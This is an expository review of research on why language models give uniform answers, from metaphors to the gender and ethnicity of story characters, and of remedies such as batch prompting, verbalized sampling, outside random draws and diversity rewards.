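The assistant's format may narrow its content. Fortier and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that structured formatting templates reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested another part of the format by making the Think models skip their written reasoning. Accuracy on hard problems fell sharply, but the answers became no more varied on most tasks, so removing a format after training evidently doesn't restore the variety lost in training. Stories were a partial exception, regaining 0.046 of the 0.34 in variety that they had lost since the base model.

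Fortier and colleagues asked what happens when training teaches a model little except a format. They first compared training stages in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at two sizes each. Answers to the same Infinity-Chat request were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. The ranking of requests by how similar their answers were also barely changed from stage to stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Preference optimisation therefore didn't start the similarity in these models, but supervised fine-tuning could still have created it, because the comparison left out the base models.

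To find out where the narrowing begins, researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and the researchers excluded images that might influence those topics. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors about each of the five. One image was clearly the most common for every topic except hope. When the training metaphors had the rarer form "Like Y, X is", the most common images were similar but less dominant. The fine-tuning data could not have taught the model these images directly, so this is good evidence that the preferences came from the base model.

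They next added a single metaphor for each topic to the training set:

- If it used the model's existing favourite, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the outputs, depending on the topic.
- If it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%.
- If it used an implausible image of food, the image didn't take hold. One example compared time to a sandwich, but the model still called time a river in 48% of its metaphors.

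With enough repetition, the model learned even an implausible image of time, but this took five to seven copies of the same example, compared with one for a plausible image.

### A favourite in the base model

The final experiment used three base models with no fine-tuning. Given the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 compared time to a variety of things, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." added before the same words, it called time a river in 87% of its outputs. The table shows the most common image for each topic with this assistant-style opening. The last column shows the most common images from the Llama model after fine-tuning on the set with one food image per topic.

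| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | Olmo 3 base | Qwen3 base | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river, 48% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph, 46% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow, 20% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map, 34% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | window, 13% |

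The 87% is the most extreme figure in the table. The favourite's share averages 44% over the 15 combinations of topic and base model, and time is an unusually uniform topic in newer assistants too. Still, a few friendly words were enough to produce strong favourites in models with no post-training.

People who blame later training can point to the plain opening, which drew varied answers from the base model. The answers narrowed only when the researchers used an opening that made the model sound like an assistant, as post-training does permanently. Both sides accept this result but disagree about which opening shows the base model's real tendencies.

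It may have no single set of preferences. A base model has learned from many kinds of text, and its prediction is in effect an average over the kinds that the current passage might belong to:

P(river) = P(assistant) · P(river | assistant) + P(other) · P(river | other)

Suppose that after the plain opening, assistant-style text is 10% likely, and that "river" has a probability of 87% in such text and 10% elsewhere. The overall probability of "river" is then 0.087 + 0.09, or about 18%. If fine-tuning only teaches the model that it is always writing as an assistant, the overall probability rises to 87%, even though the probability of "river" within each kind of text stays the same. Variety is then lost during post-training, although the model already favoured "river" in assistant-style text before it.

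We can check this explanation against the table. If fine-tuning only selected one kind of text, the fine-tuned Llama would have the same favourites as the base model when given the assistant-style opening. It has the same favourite for time and doubt, but different ones for nostalgia, language and hope. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge such changes and suggest that a base model holds several sets of associations, which different prompts or examples bring out. That is plausible, but it weakens their case, because if the examples determine which favourite emerges, later training strongly influences the result even when every candidate comes from the web.

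### Can later training introduce a favourite?

Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that convergence can be "amplified, but not introduced" by the fine-tuning examples. In their own results, five to seven copies, well under 1% of a training set of about a thousand examples, were enough to introduce an absurd image. The experiments also used only one small model and five topics. Real fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples, many of them written by the same few chatbots, so a pattern can recur far more than seven times.

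The narrowing in the lighthouse stories seems to begin in later training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern of Elias and the lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Parikh found a smaller case with the word "serendipity". When he asked the larger Olmo base model to pick a word, it never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the top answer, at 14%, although only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples contain it. Preference optimisation then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%, so later stages can also make a favoured word less common.

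Parikh also compared two DeepSeek models that share a base. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 of 96 categories, and the newer model's answers matched those of other developers' models about a third as often as the older one's did. The newer model, V3.2, had gone through continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, but not a separate run on web text. If the base model determined the most frequent answers, the two models should have agreed much more often.

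Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For both sides of all six values tested, the models came to favour the trained side by default, even when they had initially leaned the other way. The new default also appeared in topics left out of the training and in open-ended answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the change was nearly complete within a small fraction of the first pass through the training examples.

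Every example in that experiment pushed in the same direction, a much stronger influence than one metaphor among a thousand examples. At least one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been trained as an assistant. The results therefore show that later training can reverse a default, but not that ordinary post-training does.

For gender, though, this experiment may be the better guide. Female engineers and male nurses are common enough in web text for any base model to write about them, whereas comparisons of time to a sandwich are almost unheard of. Training a model to favour one of two familiar options is more like training it to choose between individualism and collectivism than teaching it a strange new metaphor. It should therefore be easier to change the gender a model usually gives an engineer than to make it favour the sandwich metaphor.

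### Chatbot text in the web text

The assistant-style opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", raises a different problem because it is typical of chatbots, and all three base models came out after ChatGPT's answers had spread to parts of the web. If their training text includes chatbot answers, the opening may lead a base model to imitate an existing assistant, including the metaphors that assistant uses most. The base model would then have learned the preference from web text, but the preference would have started in another model's post-training.

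Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility only for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other models to converge on a favourite. They suggest that Qwen3 may have been trained on more instruction-style text, but this is a guess because they didn't examine any of the training corpora.

One of their results counts against the idea that chatbot text explains all of the narrowing. When they gave Llama an opening with no chatbot phrases, only three well-known metaphors such as "Love is a battlefield", its metaphors about time again clustered around rivers and thieves. But a list of clichés would encourage any author to write another. Less common examples made the outputs somewhat more varied, and examples about nature led to more images from nature, such as mist and seeds.

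An older base model would provide an easy test. The LLaMA model that Kirk and colleagues used came out three months after ChatGPT, so it can have learned very little from chatbot answers. If this model also describes time as a river after the words "Sure! Happy to help.", chatbot text isn't the main cause.

### An experiment that would separate the two answers

A full test would vary the web text and the later training independently. Researchers could train one base model on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and another on the same text with chatbot answers added. They could then fine-tune two copies of each model on the same requests, one with answers by many people and the other with answers by a single chatbot. They would need to give the same requests to every model, before and after fine-tuning, and to a large group of people.

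If the copy trained only on old web text and human answers still gave much more uniform answers than the people did, the narrowing would come from the web text or from learning to predict it. If only the copies trained on a chatbot's answers narrowed, the narrowing would come from those answers. If the assistant-style opening produced strong favourites only in the base model whose training text included chatbot answers, the model would have picked up those favourites from that text.

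Existing studies cover parts of this design. Fortier and colleagues changed the examples but not the web text. Karouzos and colleagues compared two sets of examples on one base model, but the two routes also differed in other ways, including the model each round of fine-tuning started from.

No published study appears to have run the full experiment on gender or ethnicity. The comparisons of women's share across Olmo's training stages used one base model per generation, and the requests to that model were worded differently from those to the assistants. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures can't detect which perspectives are missing, so researchers still need targeted tests of demographic and cultural diversity.

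The format experiment would be easy to adapt to gender. Researchers could fine-tune a base model on stories about places and objects, which would teach it to respond to story requests without showing it any characters, and then ask it for stories about carpenters and engineers. Suppose the base model makes 80% of its carpenters men. If that share rises to 95% after the fine-tuning, learning the format has strengthened a default from the web text. If engineers become mostly women only after the researchers add stories about female engineers, the added stories caused the reversal. The number of stories needed would show how easily ordinary post-training could cause such a reversal by accident.

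The same design would work for ethnicity, as long as the researchers identified ethnicity the same way for the base model and every later copy.

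## Which distribution should stories follow, and can models be made to follow it?

If later training can change the engineer in a model's stories from usually a man to usually a woman, developers could also train the model towards a particular share of women. They would need to choose that share and find a way to produce it across stories for people who each see only their own.

### Four targets for a hundred chief executives

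Women are 33.0% of chief executives in the United States, according to the labour statistics that Zheng and colleagues used in 2026. For 100 stories about an American chief executive, the possible targets differ widely:

| Target | Women among the 100 |
|---|---|
| Labour statistics | 33 |
| Equal shares | 50 |
| Human writing | As many as in 100 comparable stories by people |
| The request and its setting | 0 to 100, depending on place, period and plot |
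| What six recent models wrote | 77 to 100 |

The argument for following labour statistics is accuracy. Someone who reads about many fictional executives will form an impression of who runs companies, and a cast that matches the statistics makes that impression accurate. The argument is strongest when readers use stories as information, as in a careers lesson. But the statistics also reflect whatever has kept women from becoming executives. They describe one country at one time, and they don't cover fictional occupations such as wizard.

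Dimgba and colleagues argue for equal shares, which guarantee that under-represented groups are visible and work against stereotypes. If every job has the same mix of people, readers can't infer a character's job from their gender. Dimgba and colleagues use four ethnic groups, so people of European descent make up 25% of characters. White people held about 76% of American jobs in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*. That figure includes many Hispanic people, whom Dimgba and colleagues count separately.

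Human writing is a natural target for fiction because novelists don't choose characters to match the workforce. If stories by models replace stories by people, readers lose the range of characters that people would have written, so models should match that range. This target also covers plots, names and settings, which the other targets ignore. But it would bring back old imbalances, such as children's books in which more than 90% of the wolves are male. Somebody would also have to count the chief executives in human stories before there was a figure for models to match.

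Some requests specify a setting, and the characters can then match it. A story about the boardroom of an American carmaker in 1955 needs a male chief executive to be believable, and shares based on American ethnic groups don't suit a story set in Lagos. Matching the setting gives users what they asked for, but many users ask only for a story about "a CEO", and the model then still needs one of the other targets.

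For some errors, the choice between matching labour statistics and giving each group an equal share matters less, because both targets require a change in the same direction. All six recent models wrote more female chief executives than either target, so meeting either one would take fewer. Claude 3 Opus wrote only male butchers, so meeting either target would take more women in that job. The targets conflict much more over ethnicity. A cast with 25% of its characters of European descent meets the equal-shares target exactly but is far from the makeup of the American workforce.

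### When variety is wanted

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variety is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. Varied answers are errors when someone asks who runs Microsoft, and failures when a model should refuse dangerous requests however people phrase them. In brainstorming and fiction, users value variety because they want new ideas. Where the aim is fair representation, uniform answers leave people out.

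A request for a story usually involves both of the last two aims. Both favour variety, one in the form of novelty and the other as coverage of the population. A model could satisfy only one of them, for example by writing equal numbers of male and female lighthouse keepers, or a hundred original plots with the same kind of hero. Aims can also conflict. Dhingra cites research on medical uses of models, where leaving out a patient's age and race can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. The scheme identifies such conflicts but doesn't resolve them or specify how much variety is enough.

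Google's Gemini chatbot is a well-known example of a target applied in the wrong setting. In February 2024, Google paused the chatbot's generation of images of people after users who asked for a German soldier from 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The same tuning would have been reasonable for "a doctor", but historical facts limit who can plausibly appear in a picture of a German soldier from 1943.

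### One story cannot be balanced

If each story has one chief executive, a target of 33% women in that role can only be met across many stories. But the model usually writes those stories for different people in separate conversations, so it has no record of the others when it writes each one.

Chance can solve this problem without any record. If each chief executive has a 33% probability of being a woman, the expected total is 33, with a standard deviation of

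√(100 × 0.33 × 0.67) = 4.7

About 95% of such sets of a hundred would include between 24 and 42 women. Over 10,000 stories, the share would nearly always be within one percentage point of the target.

An instruction works differently, because the model may follow it the same way every time. Suppose a developer tells the model to counter the shortage of women among chief executives. In any one conversation, the obvious way to comply is to make the character a woman, so all hundred stories end up with a woman in charge. The totals are wrong for the same reason as when a program gives every voter the most likely label. This could be part of why recent models overshoot, though outsiders don't know whether companies train their models with such a rule. Telling the model to avoid gendered words has a different drawback, since neutral wording mostly removed female characters from the stories about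 talking animals.

A remedy therefore has to put many characters into one reply, randomise each reply, or keep a shared count across replies. Dhingra distinguishes variety within a reply from variety across replies, and cites research in which current models tend to pack several viewpoints into one answer instead of giving different answers to different people. A story with one main character leaves little room for variety within a reply.

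### Twenty-four stories in one reply

Dimgba and colleagues avoided the coordination problem by asking for 24 stories at once. They covered 25 occupational groups from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, such as healthcare, sales and construction. They tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo, with three versions of the request, which produced 5,400 stories in total.

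The plain version asked for stories about 24 different professionals, each with an ethnicity and a gender. A second version also asked for an "equal and balanced proportion" of ethnicities and genders. The third used the researchers' method, Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation (BAME). They counted the characters in the stories from the plain version, showed the model the counts and asked it to explain the imbalance. They then requested 24 new stories with the model's explanation in the prompt.

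Gender was close to parity before any correction. The table shows how many of the 25 occupational groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Request | Women overall | Equal | More women | More men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Plain | 51.5% | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| | Balance | 51.8% | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| | Explanation | 50.2% | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Plain | 51.5% | 8 | 10 | 7 |
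| | Balance | 50.3% | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| | Explanation | 50.3% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Plain | 51.5% | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| | Balance | 52.9% | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| | Explanation | 53.8% | 8 | 17 | 0 |

Asking for balance worked better than the explanations in two of the three models. In GPT-4 Turbo, the explanations left two fewer groups equal than the plain request did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

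Ethnicity was further from the target of 25% for each group. In all three models, characters of Asian and Pacific Islander descent, a category that here includes people from the Middle East, were over-represented, especially in science, healthcare and management. Characters of European descent generally came second. Those of African and Hispanic descent were too few, particularly in healthcare, engineering and food service. Dimgba and colleagues give exact shares for two other models, which they tested on two occupational groups:

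| Descent of the characters | Engineers, o4-mini | Designers, o4-mini | Engineers, Qwen2.5 Max | Designers, Qwen2.5 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 17% | 25% | 17% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 42% | 33% | 42% | 38% |
| European | 25% | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The engineers include architects, and the designers include artists. Each column is a single batch, so 42% is ten characters and 13% is three. The researchers say these shares confirm that their method generalises, but the shares seem to come from the plain request, in which case they confirm only the imbalance.

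The explanations improved the ethnic balance, though not always by much. For GPT-4 Turbo, the average total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.235 with the plain request to 0.203. In a batch of 24, about five characters would have to change group to make the shares equal, instead of nearly six.

The gains were larger for combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Hispanic women. Each of the eight combinations should fill three places in a batch. Claude's averages ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times that number with the request for balance, and from 0.7 to 1.3 times with the explanations. Llama's range narrowed from 0.6–1.8 to 0.85–1.3, while GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed (0.65–2.0 to 0.63–1.8). The overall improvement was statistically significant in all three models.

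The explanations may not have caused the improvement. The request that included them also asked for equal proportions of "genders within each ethnicity", which is the result that improved most. The simpler request for balance did not mention this. A fourth version, with that phrase but without the explanations, would show which of them mattered. The explanations are also uncertain evidence about causes. When asked about the personal care workers in its stories, GPT-4 Turbo replied that it couldn't see the stories, then offered general reasons for diversity. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations as text that brings out recurring associations, without claiming that it describes how the model works.

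The method may also have changed how characters are portrayed. Dimgba and colleagues report that Claude's common words for Asian and Pacific Islander characters shifted from "explained" and "patient" to "optimized" and "led", which suggests more active roles. This evidence comes from word clouds and clusters of words, and some of the new words could come from the explanations in the prompt. The shares may be better after correction, but in the sample stories each cook still makes the food of their own ethnic group. In Llama's plain batch, a Greek woman makes feta and a Japanese man makes sushi. In the corrected batch, an African American woman called Jamal cooks soul food, Carlos bakes empanadas, Rohan sells chicken tikka masala and a Nigerian caterer serves jollof rice.

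### Why a batch differs from an ordinary request

Women made up about half the characters in these batches, but 65% to 80% in most models when Chen and colleagues opened a separate conversation for each story. The models were apparently balancing each batch as they wrote it, which they can't do across separate conversations. If a model chose each character's gender independently, with even odds, a batch of 24 would have exactly 12 women only 16% of the time, or in about four of 25 occupational groups. With the plain request, eight to eleven groups had exactly 12.

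This is directly visible in the reasoning that Qwen2.5 Max wrote before its stories, which included a list of 24 ethnicities, a plan to pair them with 24 jobs, and the idea of alternating between men and women. The much shorter reasoning from o4-mini also mentioned a mix of genders and ethnic groups, but the model showed no reasoning when the researchers asked for only one story.

Naming ethnicity in the request also changes the task, because it tells the model to vary ethnicity, which an ordinary request for a story about an engineer doesn't mention. When Shieh and colleagues tested models from 2023 without mentioning ethnicity, the models made 71% to 84% of the characters in neutral stories white. Differences between the models may explain part of this contrast. The stories also differ in length, since a request for one story often produced more than 800 words, while the very short stories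 in a batch leave little room for a character to do anything.

### Critique and voting

An earlier remedy also worked within a single reply. In *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023) gave Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, requests such as "Can you name some CEOs?" for 105 professions. The model first answered, then wrote five critiques of how its answer lacked diversity. It used all five critiques to write five new versions, then voted for the version that was most diverse and answered the question best.

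Diversity here is the entropy, in bits, within each reply. Without the method, it was 0.02 for gender and 0.04 for ethnicity. The method raised these to 0.33 and 0.76, or to 0.49 and 1.08 when the prompt also included worked examples. For two genders, 0.49 bits is a split of about 89 to 11, so the lists were still far from equal. Telling the model to answer "such that it has diversity" hardly helped (0.03 and 0.10), whereas asking the newer Claude and Llama models for balance helped more.

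The original diversity scores were too low because replies that named nobody counted as having no diversity. Only 26% of the original replies named anyone, compared with 96% with the method and the examples. Dividing each average by the share of replies with names gives an increase from roughly 0.08 to 0.51 bits for gender, and from 0.15 to 1.13 bits for ethnicity. Diversity therefore still improved, but part of the original gap came from replies that named nobody, such as "Yes".

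Lahoti and colleagues also tested whether the method would add unwanted variety. For requests for female musicians, the answers still mostly named women but varied their ethnicity. Four months later, the Gemini image generator did add unwanted variety. The method's main drawback is the computation it requires, since each answer takes several critiques, rewrites and votes.

The method is poorly suited to stories written in separate conversations. A critique of one story about a male chief executive could point out the absence of women, and the rewrite would make the executive a woman. If the same happened in every conversation, the imbalance would reverse. The method also changes only each group's share of the list, because its prompts and measures concern who is on the list, not how the reply describes them.

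### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that raters' preference for familiar text narrows a model's answers, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for five stories and the probability of each, instead of a single story. A program can then pick one of the five at random.

They reason that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to any request. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that response is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a varied list. They argue that this list approximates the range the base model learned from its training text.

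They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, with 30 outputs for each writing prompt. Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, as a percentage:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

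Human raters also found stories more varied when the model was asked for several stories with their probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with the ordinary request, 2.76 with a request for several stories, and 3.06 when the request also asked for probabilities. Users can also ask for answers whose probability is below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more variety. The stated probabilities are only rough, though, and the five in the researchers' coffee example add up to 0.62.

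With the basic version, texts from smaller models scored 4.3 points lower on quality, as judged by another model, and texts from larger models scored 2.7 points lower. Having the models reason first removed most of that loss in the smaller ones and turned it into a small gain in the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues note that quality falls if the user asks for too many answers at once.

It is less clear that asking for probabilities helps. Asking for a simple list without them accounted for more than half of the gain in diversity for stories and nearly all of it for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared requests for every possible answer to simple questions, with and without probabilities. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers within its first 100 without probabilities and 87.2% with them. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.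 However, these questions have a fixed set of answers, unlike stories, and the probabilities did make a difference in human ratings of stories.

These diversity scores don't show who appears in the stories. If the theory is right, verbalized sampling moves a model towards the proportions of its base model, and so towards those of human writing on the web. If the base model makes 80% of its carpenters men, verbalized sampling would at best reproduce that 80%. The only comparison with a human distribution comes from Zhang and colleagues' simulations of conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the amounts donated came closer to those that real participants gave.

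Verbalized sampling can work across separate requests only if each user's story is picked at random from the list. If every user receives the first story, or the one with the highest stated probability, much of the variety disappears. The fix for repeated character names adds such a random pick. Verbalized sampling may change portrayals along with plots, but a more varied set of stories could still give the same roles to the same groups.

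### Drawing traits outside the model

Developers can reach a chosen share more directly if a program picks the character's gender before the model starts writing. For each request for a story about a chief executive, the program randomly draws "woman" with a probability of 33% and adds the result to the instructions. If developers want exactly 33 women in every hundred stories, the program can instead shuffle a list of 100 entries, 33 of them marked "woman", and use the next entry for each request. It must then keep track of its place in the list across all conversations, which the random draw doesn't require.

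The same program could draw an age, a home town or a setting, which would also move some stories away from the lighthouse. Traits that depend on one another need to be drawn together, because drawing them separately would lose the connection. If the target is the workforce, for example, the program should draw gender and ethnicity as a pair from a table of their combinations in that job.

The accuracy of the shares would then depend on how reliably the model follows instructions. It usually does, but Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes made the nurse a woman even when the opening words called for a man. It is harder to know when to leave the request unchanged, because a draw that ignores "in 1943" would repeat Google's mistake.

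Random draws don't correct portrayals, and stating a trait may make them worse. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), researchers told five models to describe themselves as people of different identities. Descriptions by non-binary personas were the least varied and had the most marked words, which set a group's texts apart from others. Descriptions by male personas were among the most varied. *StereoTales* fixed one trait of each main character in its story requests, and every model still made harmful associations. A program could give the model a character's name instead of a label, but names have associations too. For example, GPT-4o mini made most people with supposedly white names Jewish.

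Changing the language of the request is another way to add variety from outside the model. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) tested this on the professions used by Lahoti and colleagues and found a wider range of nationalities, ethnicities and regions than competing prompts produced. The method doesn't control how large a share each group gets. It could also import stereotypes, because many of the harmful associations in *StereoTales* were specific to a few languages.

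### Training on many answers at once

Training can solve the coordination problem. During reinforcement learning, a model commonly writes many answers to the same request, so a program can compare the share of each kind of answer with a target and adjust the rewards. After training, the model can draw each story independently.

One suitable reward for a character from group g is

r(g) = ln (target share of g / current share of g)

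Penalising the KL divergence between the model's shares and the target gives each story a reward of ln(target share/model share). Suppose the target is 33% women and the model makes 90% of its chief executives women. A story about a woman then gets a reward of ln(0.33/0.90), or −1.0, and a story about a man gets ln(0.67/0.10), or 1.9. Training therefore favours men, but both rewards approach zero as the shares approach the target. A fixed bonus for one group would not shrink in this way, so it could push the shares past the target. Supervised fine-tuning on stories with the chosen proportions should work like the KL penalty, because it also rewards matching those proportions.

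The reward requires a program that identifies each character's group. Programs can do this fairly reliably for gender but much less reliably for ethnicity. Unless the reward is extended to cover how characters are described, a model could reach 33% while making every female chief executive empathetic and every male one decisive.

Most work on diversity in training has a different aim. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that users can steer how varied its answers are. In mathematics and programming, the model's answers stayed varied during later reinforcement learning, while those of a model that started from standard fine-tuning became less varied. Variety helps there because a model that tries more solutions has more to learn from. That result doesn't show who would appear in the model's stories. A general reward for dissimilar stories would probably vary the plots more than the cast, since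 changing "he" to "she" barely alters a text's embedding.

### Changing the weights

Researchers can also change some of a model's weights without further training. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, run a model on short creative instructions, such as "Surprise me", and non-creative ones, such as "Be precise". They score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal that reaches it. They then select the weights that rank near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others, and increase them by a fixed percentage.

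They tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to name ten words as different in meaning as possible. Before the change, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its answers on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families. The change reduced this share by 10.2 percentage points. In longer tasks, 720 human raters found the answers given after the change more original and surprising, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

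However, the answers remained much alike. When the models suggested unusual uses for objects, the average similarity between one model's answers fell by only 2.4%, and for invented game-show challenges it fell by 5.5%. Verbalized sampling, tested on different tasks and models, raised the diversity score for stories by more than half. In Schapiro and colleagues' study, the raters also found the suggested uses less useful, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 3.1 points. When the researchers tried to protect the weights that mattered for that test, accuracy fell slightly further, which they take as evidence that the same weights serve both purposes.

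The experiment included no stories and no count of characters, so the method's effect on shares and portrayals is unknown. There is no strong reason to expect a particular effect on gender, because "Surprise me" doesn't specify what should be surprising. A model might write more male nurses, or it might only make the settings stranger. Only people with access to a model's weights can use the method, which excludes users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

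### Combining remedies

Among these methods, an outside draw controls shares most directly, while an instruction is better suited to portrayals, since forbidding stereotypical depictions helped in *StereoTales*. Unlike a request for balance, a ban on stereotypes can apply to each story separately when the stereotype is visible in that story, as when a new employee does nothing but receive help. The ban works less well for patterns that are visible only across many stories. One Nigerian caterer who serves jollof rice is unremarkable, and a model that avoided jollof rice in every such story would create a new kind of uniformity. A draw could also handle these patterns if developers used it to set what characters do as well as who they are. For example, it could assign the role of tutor to one of two characters independently of their ethnicity.
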